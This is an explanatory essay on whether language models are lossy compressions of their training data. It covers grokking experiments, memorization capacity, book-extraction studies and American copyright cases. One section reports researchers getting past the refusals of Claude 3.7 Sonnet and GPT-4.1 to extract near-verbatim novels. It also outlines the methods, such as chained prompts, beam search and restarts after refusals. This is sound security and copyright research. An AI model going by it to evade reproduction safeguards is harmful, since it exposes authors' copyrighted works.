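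Deciding what counts as a loss is a further problem in lossy compression of text. A compressed photograph can be judged against the original, but Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that a chatbot's answer usually has no such standard, because another wording may serve the user just as well. They reduced text to about 3% of its original size by asking a model to rewrite its answer concisely and then applying arithmetic coding.

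They then compressed much further by having a small model, Claude Haiku, attempt a problem and ask ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. A larger model, Claude Opus, answered them, and Haiku tried again. Only the ten answers had to be sent, which took 10 bits instead of the thousands in a full solution, so Haiku had to supply the rest itself. On a set of school mathematics problems that Opus could solve and Haiku had got wrong, Haiku now solved 23%. But it solved 19% when it answered its own questions, so most of the improvement came from trying again.

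### Removing the randomness and adding it back

Fortnow had made a similar point about wording in his February 2023 reply to Chiang, *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate*. He observed that lossy compression tries to recreate the original, whereas ChatGPT doesn't need to. Many different Wikipedia articles could be written on any subject, and some would be as good as the existing one. He suggested thinking of everything people have written as one random example of what they might have written. In his account, training removes the randomness and keeps the regularities, as a factory removes water from orange juice to make concentrate. When the model writes, it adds new randomness and produces a different example of the same kind.

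Fortnow's mathematical version of this resembles the two-part formula. A short program describes a set of possible articles, and further bits identify the real one. The program corresponds to the model, and the further bits to the data given the model. A reader of his blog objected that Chiang's "original" was the knowledge in the training text rather than its exact words, so the JPEG comparison could still hold. That is a fair defense of Chiang, but it makes the comparison harder to test, because there is no agreed way to measure how blurred a piece of knowledge is.

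A language model can literally be used to decompress text, through a method called arithmetic coding. If the bits given to the decoder encode a particular article, it returns that article word for word. If the bits are random, it returns a new text, as if the text had been sampled from the model. The model is the same in both cases, and the first text is a copy because of the bits supplied to the decoder.

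The comparison between training and making a concentrate has two weak points. First, training removes some facts as if they were random detail. A model treats a rarely mentioned birthday this way, for example, and makes up a new one. Second, training can memorize passages. If a model gives each token in a 100-token passage a probability of 0.99, more than a third of all random inputs will make the decoder return the passage exactly, once it has the text leading up to it. Almost no randomness is left to remove or add, and the concentrate contains that particular text.

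## What does grokking show about memorizing and learning a rule?

An ideal code would replace a long list of sums with a short rule for adding. Ordinary training doesn't minimize description length, though, so only experiments can show whether real networks go from memorizing the sums to learning the rule. The clearest experiments train small networks on part of an arithmetic table. Some of these networks soon get every training example right but fail on the other entries, and begin to get those right only much later. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking."

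### Filling in a table

The tables come from modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Addition modulo 113 works the same way with the numbers 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on part of such a table and tested them on the rest. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, where dividing a by b means finding the number that gives a when multiplied by b. They trained the network on half of the table's 9,312 entries. They gave it each number as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. They compare the task to solving a Sudoku puzzle.

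The network got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. On the other half of the table, it did hardly better than guessing until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect accuracy only after nearly a million.

The delay depended on how much of the table the network trained on. In a similar table, for combining ways of reordering five objects, removing 1% of the data when the network had only 25–30% of it lengthened the delay by 40–50%. With much more data, accuracy on the training entries and the held-out entries rose almost together. On some tables, such as the one for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalized within the allotted training, even with 95% of the entries.

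### How one network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a network that had learned addition modulo 113. It was a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it had trained on 30% of the table, or about 3,830 of the 12,769 sums. They found that it adds by turning dials:

1. It converts each number into an angle. On the simplest possible dial, the number 5 would sit five steps around a circle of 113. The network uses five other dials, on which each unit moves the pointer 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps.
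2. It combines the angles for a and b into the angle for a + b. It does this with the trigonometric identities taught in school, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The wrapping around takes care of itself, because a full turn brings the pointer back to where it started.
3. For each possible answer c, it turns the pointer back by c and scores how close it lands to zero. The score is the cosine of the remaining angle, which is 1 for an exact return and −1 for the opposite side of the dial.
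4. It adds up the scores from the five dials, and the answer with the highest total wins.

With only one dial, too many wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. On the 14-step dial, an answer wrong by 8 lands 112 steps from zero, almost a full turn, and scores 0.998. On the 35-step dial, the same answer lands nearly opposite zero and scores −0.99, while the right answer scores 1 on every dial.

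Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five dials made the network's predictions much worse, while deleting everything else cut its loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had been making the predictions slightly worse. Networks trained with other settings can solve the same table by different methods, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

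### From stored answers to a rule

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the network's final method, they could measure how much the network relied on it at each point in training. For one measure, they kept only the five dials in the output and tested how well these worked alone. For the other, they removed the dials and tested the network on its training examples to see how well it could do from stored answers.

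For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network learned the examples without using the dials. Over the next 8,000 passes, its ordinary scores hardly changed, but it did worse and worse on the training examples when the dials were removed. It was gradually starting to use the rule on sums whose answers it had memorized. Between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, the weights shrank sharply and the stored answers disappeared, and only then did accuracy on unseen sums jump. The rule had formed well before the jump, but someone looking only at the network's answers would have concluded that it was still just memorizing.

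### The length of the table and the length of the rule

The full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. The 113 possible answers are equally common, so each entry takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, and the whole table takes about 87,000 bits, roughly 11 kilobytes. Using the fact that a + b equals b + a would cut that nearly in half. The rule can be written in code as (a+b)%113, which takes nine characters, or 72 bits, less than a list of eleven answers. In MDL terms, storing the table compresses nothing, as with a passage that appears only once.

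The file of weights stays the same size when a network groks. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied has roughly 227,000 weights, which take up about 900 kilobytes at the usual 32 bits each, or some eighty times as much as the table. But the amount of detail in the weights that affects the answers can shrink.

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured the detail in the weights of networks trained on arithmetic tables modulo 113. They rounded and simplified the weights as far as they could without changing the loss by more than a fixed amount, then compressed the result with an ordinary compression program. The compressed size rose while the network memorized and fell as it generalized. It stayed high in networks trained without any pressure toward simple weights, which never generalized. Compressing the weights without simplifying them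 first showed almost no change, since most of their digits are left over from the random values set at the start of training. DeMoss and colleagues compare their method to JPEG, but here the researchers apply the lossy compression to the network, and the simplified network predicts the training data.

Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, used a different measure. They estimated how many simple formulas, each covering some of the possible inputs, it would take to roughly describe a network's behavior. For addition modulo 31, the number fell steadily between memorizing and generalizing, but in a task on strings of binary digits, it rose again for a while after the network had generalized.

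A rule also takes up much more room in a network than in a line of code. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) found that small transformers memorizing random answers could store about 0.785 bits per weight. At that rate, storing half of the division table modulo 113 would take about 55,000 weights. The smallest networks that learned both the training entries and the unseen ones were only slightly smaller. They also found that small networks generalized with no delay, including some that had room to store all the answers, so memorizing is not a necessary first stage of learning. Grokking began at about the size where a network could memorize faster than it could find the rule.

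### Why small weights can favor the rule

Developers commonly train networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that pulls every weight toward zero. Varma, Shah and colleagues use this penalty in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) to explain why a network would stop relying on memorized answers that already work.

A circuit is a part of the network that computes answers. A memorizing circuit and a rule-based circuit can both get every training example right. Either one can still lower the loss by giving its correct answers more confidently, but this usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Training therefore strengthens the more efficient circuit, the one that reaches a given level of confidence with smaller weights, and the other fades.

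Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A memorizing circuit needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, while a circuit that uses the rule handles new examples without larger weights. The rule should therefore be more efficient above some critical number of examples. Grokking happens when the rule is more efficient but takes longer to learn. Varma and colleagues tested the claim about weights by training networks on random answers, which can only be memorized. These networks needed larger weights for more examples, and networks that used the rule did not.

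The theory also predicted an effect nobody had reported: a network that had learned the rule should go back to memorizing if it continued training on too few examples. When Varma and colleagues tried this, accuracy on the rest of the table fell to almost zero, an effect they named ungrokking. They also trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, just above their estimate of the critical number, and at least six settled at middling accuracy, one of them at 83%. With an ideal code, the rule would take less space than memorizing after eleven sums, but these networks needed more than a hundred times as many.

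Weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Power and colleagues used none in their best-known run, and the network still generalized, though very late. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained did not grok without weight decay or a similar penalty. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete and suspect that training without weight decay also favors efficient solutions, but more weakly. DeMoss and colleagues, like Abudy and colleagues, point out that small weights don't guarantee a simple network.

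Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, ran 384 combinations of settings on modular arithmetic tables. Among 20 runs chosen for closer study, 14 had a real delay between memorizing and generalizing, and in all 14 the weights shrank during that delay, to a median of 42% of their earlier overall size. Doubling the share of the table used for training cut the time to generalize by about three quarters, while doubling the network's width cut it by only about a sixth. Nearly every network generalized at the higher settings of weight decay, but fewer than 60% did at the lowest. Kataria conjectures that below a threshold of weight decay, a network keeps its stored answers however long it trains. But the runs stopped at 150,000 steps, and the division network of Power and colleagues took several times as long to generalize, so some of the networks that failed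 may only have needed more training.

### What a lossy copy cannot do

The addition network correctly answers nearly all of the roughly 8,900 sums, out of 12,769, that were left out of its training. A lossy copy of the training examples could contain blurred versions of those examples, but not the missing entries. Averaging neighbors, as image software does for a missing pixel, would work in an ordinary addition table, where each entry lies halfway between the ones on either side. But this network received its numbers as unrelated symbols, so it first had to learn how the numbers are arranged, which is most of the rule. Chiang acknowledged that the best way to compress a file of sums is to work out arithmetic, and small networks can do that.

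A network that has learned the rule will return 37 for 100 + 50 modulo 113 whether or not that sum was in its training data, so a correct answer isn't evidence that the network stored the sum. Similarly, OLMo 2 correctly continued Wikipedia passages that weren't in its training data.

Grammar and common phrases make some of a novel's words predictable, but no rule produces its particular sentences the way a rule produces an arithmetic table. If a model that knows English but not the book needs 4 bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens takes about 50 kilobytes. A network that recites the novel has to store roughly that much information about it, and further training can't replace the text with a formula. Birthdays can't be derived from a rule either. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, but those tasks also have regularities to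 find.

Large language models train on both text that follows rules and text that has to be memorized, and one network can hold a rule along with memorized exceptions. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks on half of the addition table after replacing up to 80% of the training answers with wrong ones. Large networks memorized the wrong answers, which made their answers to unseen sums less accurate. When the researchers kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron (a calculating unit in the network), accuracy on unseen sums became nearly perfect. The networks had learned to add, but the memorized errors had masked it. Sorting whole neurons into a rule group and a memory group worked less well, because the rule and the memorized answers were spread across the same neurons. A language model's skill at arithmetic therefore doesn't rule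 out that it has also memorized whole novels.

### Grokking in language models

Some language models appear to add much as the small network does. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three models, including the older open-weight GPT-J, represent numbers as points on a helix and combine them in a similar way. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes models using a messier method for arithmetic, a "bag of heuristics".

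It is harder to establish whether the delay occurs in language models, since they usually train on most of their text about once and have no table with missing entries. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten saved versions of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights, from different points in training. They counted a training passage as memorized once the model's loss on it had become low and stayed low. In mathematics, code, common sense and science, scores on standard tests began to rise steadily only after the model had memorized many related passages, and the delay was longer for harder material. OLMoE sends each input through a few of its many subnetworks, and the routes for different passages grew more alike after the loss had leveled off. The correlations between this similarity and the test scores were stronger than 0.9.

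That correlation comes from at most ten versions, and two quantities that both rise or fall steadily will often correlate. "Memorized" also means something weaker here than in extraction research, since a low loss can come from good prediction rather than memorization. Li and colleagues note that the loss may settle before the model has trained on some of the text.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the OLMoE study retrained each version slightly before testing it and had no separate set of unseen examples. They trained models of 35 to 130 million weights on about 200 million tokens of web text, then tested whether the models gave a higher probability to the correct sentence in pairs such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". They separated the pairs whose key phrase,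 such as "this sketch", had appeared word for word in the training text from the rest.

In five of the six grammar topics that suited the method, the models reached 80% accuracy on phrases they had seen, then took another 100 to 900 training steps to reach it on unseen ones. Random regroupings of the same pairs did not reproduce this gap. For most topics, the number of bits needed to encode the unseen phrases fell mainly during that interval and then leveled off, as one would expect if the models were learning the grammatical pattern then.

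The effect is much milder than in the arithmetic tables, where the network needed about a thousand times as many steps to generalize as to memorize. Muckatira and colleagues point out that the models had been trained on other sentences with the same grammar, so an unseen phrase didn't require an unseen rule. Phrases that occur on the web also tend to use more common words. The random regroupings don't control for this, so familiar vocabulary may account for part of the gap.

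## How much of the training data can be recovered from the weights?

A network can hold both general rules and memorized text, so we can infer little from its abilities about how much of its training data it keeps. The size of the weights sets an upper limit on that amount. Researchers need experiments to find out which works a network has kept, and since 2025 they have run them on whole books.

### How much fits

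The weights of Stable Diffusion, the image model that Emad Mostaque described as a compressed file of images, are too small to contain a copy of every training image, even a blurry one. According to publicly given figures, its developers trained it on about 2 billion images, which took up about 100 terabytes, and its weights take up 2 to 4 gigabytes. The original images averaged about 50 kilobytes each, but the weights have room for only 1 to 2 bytes per image. Two bytes can represent only 65,536 different values, too few to give each image its own number.

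But the average storage per image doesn't determine how much of any particular image the weights retain. The same 2 gigabytes could hold 40,000 of the images at their original size and nothing from the rest. A working image model can't use all its weights this way, because it also has to learn how to generate images, but it could still store a few training images in detail.

A model's file size also overstates how much training data it can hold, because most of the digits in each weight don't store any. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the usable capacity by training small language models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a dictionary of 2,048, so it takes 704 bits to write down. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can only predict them by storing them. The researchers calculated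 how many bits each string would take to write down with the trained model's help. If a string took 100 bits, for instance, the model had memorized the other 604.

As the number of training strings grew, the total that a model memorized rose and then leveled off. The ceiling was roughly proportional to the number of weights, at about 3.6 bits per weight. These models stored each weight in 16 bits, and doubling that to 32 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

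Nobody knows whether this figure holds for commercial models. The networks had between 100,000 and 20 million weights, so the largest was thousands of times smaller than a commercial model, and Morris and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other data, designs or training methods. Song and Ye used the same approach to get their lower figure of 0.785 bits per weight in other small transformers. Training may also leave some of a network's capacity unused, which would make both figures too low.

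If the figure of 3.6 bits did hold for a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, about the scale of Llama 3 70B, the model would have

- a total capacity of 70 billion × 3.6 = 252 billion bits, or about 31 gigabytes
- a capacity per training token of 252 billion ÷ 15 trillion = about 0.017 bits

At 4 bits per token, the training text would need about 240 times that capacity. But a novel of 100,000 tokens takes only about 400,000 bits, so the same capacity could hold some 630,000 novels, or more than 130,000 at Song and Ye's lower figure. The real number must be far smaller, since a language model also has to store grammar, facts and everything else it has learned. Still, a single novel would use less than two millionths of that capacity. The model therefore can't hold a copy of all its training text, though its average capacity doesn't rule out copies of some of it.

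Morris and colleagues also tested real text, using web pages with all duplicates removed. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a 64-token passage and checked whether it completed the rest. Models trained on very small collections could complete every passage. As the collections grew, the share of passages completed correctly fell until it was the same as for passages the models had never seen, so by then the models were completing passages correctly because the text was predictable.

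Of the 20 passages that a model memorized most from one mostly English collection, 17 contained text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese sequence from a single token. A model can use its general knowledge of English to predict an ordinary English sentence, but it probably has to store a rare Japanese one.

### Harry Potter and Sandman Slim

Lemley and Cooper point out that machine-learning researchers had studied extraction for years before copyright lawyers took an interest in it. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that language models could output passages of their training text word for word, and in 2023 Carlini and others extracted training pictures from image models. The usual test for text gives a model 50 tokens of a training passage and checks whether it continues with the next 50. Researchers normally run this test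 on a random sample and report the average, which is usually low, but an author who sues needs to know how much of one particular book can be extracted.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta and other developers had used for training. The researchers chose half at random and picked the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones, and works by authors who were suing Meta.

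The researchers moved a window of 100 tokens through each book, ten characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 overlapping windows for *The Great Gatsby*. For each window, they calculated the probability that the model would follow the first 50 tokens with exactly the next 50. Anyone who has the weights can compute this without generating any text. They counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%, or about one success in a thousand attempts. To reach that threshold, a model has to give the 50 tokens an average probability of about 87% each.

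The cutoff is strict. In a novel published in 2025, after Meta had finished training the models, every passage outside the copyright notice scored less than a trillionth of the cutoff.

The table shows what share of two novels lies in passages that a model would produce with at least a given probability. At a probability of 10%, someone would need about ten attempts on average to get the passage. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. All three models had Books3 in their training data.

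| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
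| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Training a model on a book does not guarantee that the book can be recovered from its weights. A test of Llama 3.1 70B recovered nearly all of one novel and almost nothing of another, though the model was trained on both.

These figures are for separate passages, each prompted with 50 tokens of the real book, which is an impractical way to pirate a novel. The researchers therefore also tried to make Llama 3.1 70B generate the whole Harry Potter book in one run. They gave it only "Mr. and Mrs. D", and it wrote 50 tokens at a time, using its own earlier output as the prompt for the next 50. When the output stopped at the end of a chapter, their program inserted a heading such as "CHAPTER THREE" and continued the run. The model generated all the other text after the opening.

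The model's version of the novel scored 0.992 on a measure of overlap with the real text, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting and spelling, although the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. The method involves no random choices, so the same settings produce the same book each time. The comparison with a compressed file is a good one for this novel and this model, since a few words of the opening are enough to recover nearly all of the text.

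Harry Potter was an extreme case. Most of the 200 books had less than 2% of their text in extractable passages, though many had more than 10%. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but it had memorized effectively all of *1984*. Someone could therefore use accurate figures to argue either that memorization is rare or that the model contains whole books.

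### What commercial systems produced

Commercial chatbots are harder to test, because outsiders can't see the probabilities and the companies add safeguards against reproducing books. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues got training text out of ChatGPT, but their longest word-for-word passage was only slightly over 4,000 characters. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), the study Alex Reisner relied on in *The Atlantic*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover whole books.

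In August and September 2025, they gave four systems a short piece from the start of a book and asked them repeatedly to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did so when asked, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers had got around their safeguards. The researchers counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they got these results:

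| System | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

GPT-4.1 refused to go on after the first chapter. Even so, 4% of the novel is about 3,200 words.

Claude also produced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The last two are out of copyright in the United States. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% or less of the book. None of the four systems got past the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel, or of a novel published in July 2025, which was too recent to be in the training data and served as a check on the method.

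The companies don't disclose their training data, so the researchers had to infer that these books were in it. That inference is safe for passages thousands of words long, because no system would write them by chance.

The four systems can't be ranked from this table, because each row reports a single run and the researchers chose different settings for each system to get as much text as they could. With Gemini, changing two settings that discourage repetition greatly changed the share recovered. The runs also don't show what the newer models the companies have released since would produce.

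### The dispute over fine-tuning

Many companies let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the customer's own examples. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes memorized books easier to recover from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. They used 81 books by 47 authors.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on books other than the one they were testing, either by the same author or by the Japanese novelist Haruki Murakami. They then gave it a summary of each passage in the test book and had it write the passage 100 times. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, including word-for-word passages of more than 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 7.4% on average and never matched more than 26 words in a row.

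Cooper, who led the 2025 study of open-weight models, disputes the headline figure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026). The main objection is that Liu and colleagues counted any five consecutive words that appeared anywhere in the book, in any of the 100 versions. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" would count, though any competent writer might produce it. Researchers usually require a match of about 37 words, or 50 tokens.

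The summaries may also have revealed some of the text. If a summary mentions that Frodo and his companion Sam decided one night to go down to the marsh, a model can write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" and match eight words of the book without having memorized it. Liu and colleagues removed matches copied from the summary, but only where at least five words in a row were the same.

Cooper also objects that they never ran the procedure on books published after the models were trained, which would have shown how high an unmemorized book scores. Their experiment with machine-written stories suggests that such a book may score well above zero. After fine-tuning on those stories, GPT-4o scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, which they treated as almost no extraction. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, they reported scores of 20–51% even though no single answer matched more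 than 20 consecutive words of the passage it was meant to reproduce.

Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine extraction but complains that the paper doesn't report how much of the total they make up. Another version of the paper does. When the researchers fine-tuned on a different author, the average score was 48.5%, but 77% of the matched text came from runs of five to nine words and only 5.6% from runs of 50 words or more. Multiplying 48.5% by 5.6% gives a rough estimate that these long runs cover about 3% of a typical book. The equivalent figure for fine-tuning on the same author is about 0.6%.

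This version also mentions two checks against unrelated books, which showed that the level expected by chance is well below the results. Those checks probably measure coincidence but not how much a summary of the right book helps a model.

GPT-4o still reproduces large parts of a few books under the stricter test. Its runs of more than 50 words cover 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. Fine-tuning therefore brings out long passages of some novels, but it recovers most of the text of very few books.

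### How to tell memorization from a good guess

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison with unseen text into a general test. They calculate the probabilities the model gives to passages that were not in the training data but are otherwise as similar as possible, and use these probabilities to set a cutoff.

With 5,000 unseen passages and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the cutoff is the fifth-highest probability among them. A training passage counts as memorized only if its probability is above the cutoff. A new unseen passage of the same kind has about a 5 in 5,001 chance, or 0.1%, of exceeding it.

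By this test, OLMo 2 32B had memorized about 2.6% of the fifty-token continuations of the Wikipedia passages described earlier. Greedy decoding had reproduced only 0.74% of them, so checking a single output for each passage would have missed most of the memorized text. With ten-token continuations, the test detected only 1.1%, because unseen short passages often have high probabilities too, which raises the cutoff.

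The comparison also shows that some methods would "find" memorization in almost any text. One earlier method counted a text as memorized if researchers could find a prompt shorter than the text that made the model output it. Llama 2 13B met this standard for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." Cooper and colleagues then found such a prompt for a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. The model may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but this method can't show that it did.

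For whole books, the cutoff was based on a newer book by the same author, as it was for *The Da Vinci Code*. For *The Hunger Games*, the newer book was *Sunrise on the Reaping*. It repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was probably in the training data, so the quotations were removed before the cutoff was set. For Llama 3.1 70B, the cutoffs ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorized 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Only one passage in *Killer Instinct* met the cutoff.

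Many of the memorized passages are still too improbable to obtain by sampling. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose to call a passage "extractably memorized" only if it passes the cutoff and someone could generate it within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualifies, or 18.7% if a few tokens may differ.

### What changes the result

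Models are much more likely to memorize text that is repeated in their training data, and popular books recur across the web in quotations, excerpts and pirated copies. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between a book's number of ratings on Goodreads and its average score in their experiments. The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested in 2025 had all memorized the same two regions of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain famous quotations.

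A model can recite part of a book without training on the book itself. Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books, but the test still flagged four places in *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These passages were widely copied quotations, including some from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

Larger models usually memorize more, but not always for a given book. Pythia 12B has about a sixth as many weights as Llama 3.1 70B, yet more of *Sandman Slim* could be extracted from it at the 50% level. The amounts were tiny for both models. Training choices also matter. Meta trained every generation of Llama on Books3, but newer models generally memorized more of particular books than older ones of similar size. Cooper and colleagues could not say exactly why.

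Whether a memorized passage appears can depend on the decoding method. Sampling produces a passage with a probability of 0.1% about once in a thousand attempts. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it has only one possible output and misses the passage if any of its tokens isn't ranked first. The Harry Potter run used beam search, which tracks several continuations at once, eight in this case, and drops those with the lowest overall probability. It can recover a passage that begins with an unlikely token and is nearly certain after that. Researchers can choose this method for an open-weight model, but ordinary chatbot users can't.

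Longer prompts can also make more of a book extractable. About 12.5% of *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with a prompt of 50 tokens from the book, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens. But parts of *We Were Eight Years in Power* could not be extracted at any prompt length, and neither could text from a novel published after training.

### Why a failed extraction doesn't prove absence

A model may hold text that an extraction attempt misses. GPT-4.1 stopped after one chapter of Harry Potter. When Ahmed and colleagues restarted at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text from several books. The weights hadn't changed, so the first attempt had missed text that was already in them.

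Meta has published Llama 3.1 405B both before and after the training that turns it into a chatbot, so Liu and colleagues could compare the two. They used a five-word measure that inflates the scores. The earlier version scored as high as 92% for a single book and produced word-for-word passages of up to 2,680 words. The chatbot version scored between 10.5% and 24.5%, but fine-tuning it on Murakami's novels raised the score to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Those novels can't have supplied the text of other books, so the chatbot training had probably hidden much of that text without removing it.

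For this reason, the test from the July 2026 paper supports a claim that the model memorized a passage if the passage beats the cutoff, and the researchers make no claim if it doesn't.

A model's refusal to reproduce a text is almost no evidence of what its weights contain. Low probabilities across an entire book are better evidence, because filters and refusals can't affect them. For *Sandman Slim*, less than 0.4% of the text reached even a 1% probability in any of the models tested. In *Killer Instinct*, only one passage stood out even with a probability cutoff of about 10⁻²⁴. A longer prompt might reveal more of either book, but there is no good reason to think that Llama 3.1 70B could recite them. The capacity arithmetic also supports this, since a model's weights can't hold most of its training data in any detail.

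### Why one result doesn't transfer to another

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* by the 0.1% standard. DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, two models of similar size from Chinese developers, had memorized 3.9% and 5.8%. Results from one company's model therefore don't reliably predict another's, and the table of Harry Potter results shows that they may not predict those of a later model from the same company either.

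Liu and colleagues found more agreement. Their three models came from different companies, but the scores for individual books correlated at 0.90 or higher, which they attribute to shared training data. Popular books are probably the most memorized in most large models. But a book full of common phrases would also score higher in all three models on a five-word measure, as would one whose summaries revealed more of the text, so the correlation can't be entirely due to memorization. It also shows only that the models rank books similarly, and one could still store far more of each book than another.

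The amount a model memorizes can also differ widely between books by the same author. Cooper and colleagues found this when they tested Llama 3.1 70B on books by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the writers who sued Meta.

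## How have American courts treated the claim that a model is a copy?

Llama 3.1 70B can output a Harry Potter novel almost word for word. Whether that makes its weights a copy of the novel under American law depends on section 101 of the Copyright Act, which defines copies as "material objects" that hold a work in fixed form and from which people can perceive or reproduce it. The definition, as quoted by the Society of American Archivists, covers any method of fixing the work "now known or later developed", even if people need "the aid of a machine or device" to do so.

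In 1908 the Supreme Court decided that a punched paper roll for a player piano was not a copy of the tune, since nobody could read music from the holes. When Congress wrote the present definition of a copy in 1976, it mentioned machines partly to reject that reasoning.

A hard drive that holds a JPEG counts as a copy of the picture, even though the file is a list of numbers, because a program can rebuild the picture from it. A copy can infringe if it is substantially similar to the original, so the detail that JPEG discards makes no difference. In the Napster case of 2001, federal courts readily treated MP3 files as infringing, although MP3 discards part of the sound.

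A drive that holds a model's weights is a material object, and the weights last as long as the drive does. It is less clear whether people can reproduce a particular work from the weights, since a model may recite a passage on one attempt and not on the next. Lemley and Cooper conclude that the Copyright Act does not settle this question.

Plaintiffs have also argued that a model is a derivative work, meaning one that adapts an earlier work, as a film adapts a novel. In the broadest version of this theory, a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data, even if no one shows that the weights still contain any particular text. The copy claim requires that evidence for each work. American judges have mostly ruled on the derivative-work theory, and people sometimes cite those rulings as if they had also settled the copy claim.

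### The artists' complaint against Stability AI

On 13 January 2023, four weeks before Chiang's essay appeared, the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt over their image generators. Their complaint, available on Justia as an exhibit in a separate suit, *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Inc* (2023), alleges that training caused billions of images "to be stored at and incorporated into Stable Diffusion as compressed copies" and calls the program "a 21st-century collage tool".

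Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which learns during training to estimate the random noise that software has added to pictures. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's description. The artists' lawyers relied on a diagram from a 2015 research paper, in which a spiral dissolves into noise and then reappears, slightly fuzzy. They reasoned that the model stores the steps for rebuilding each training image and that the fuzzy spiral is a lossy copy, like a JPEG or an MP3. By their account, a trained model is much like a folder of billions of JPEG files, and every picture it makes is a blend of the stored ones.

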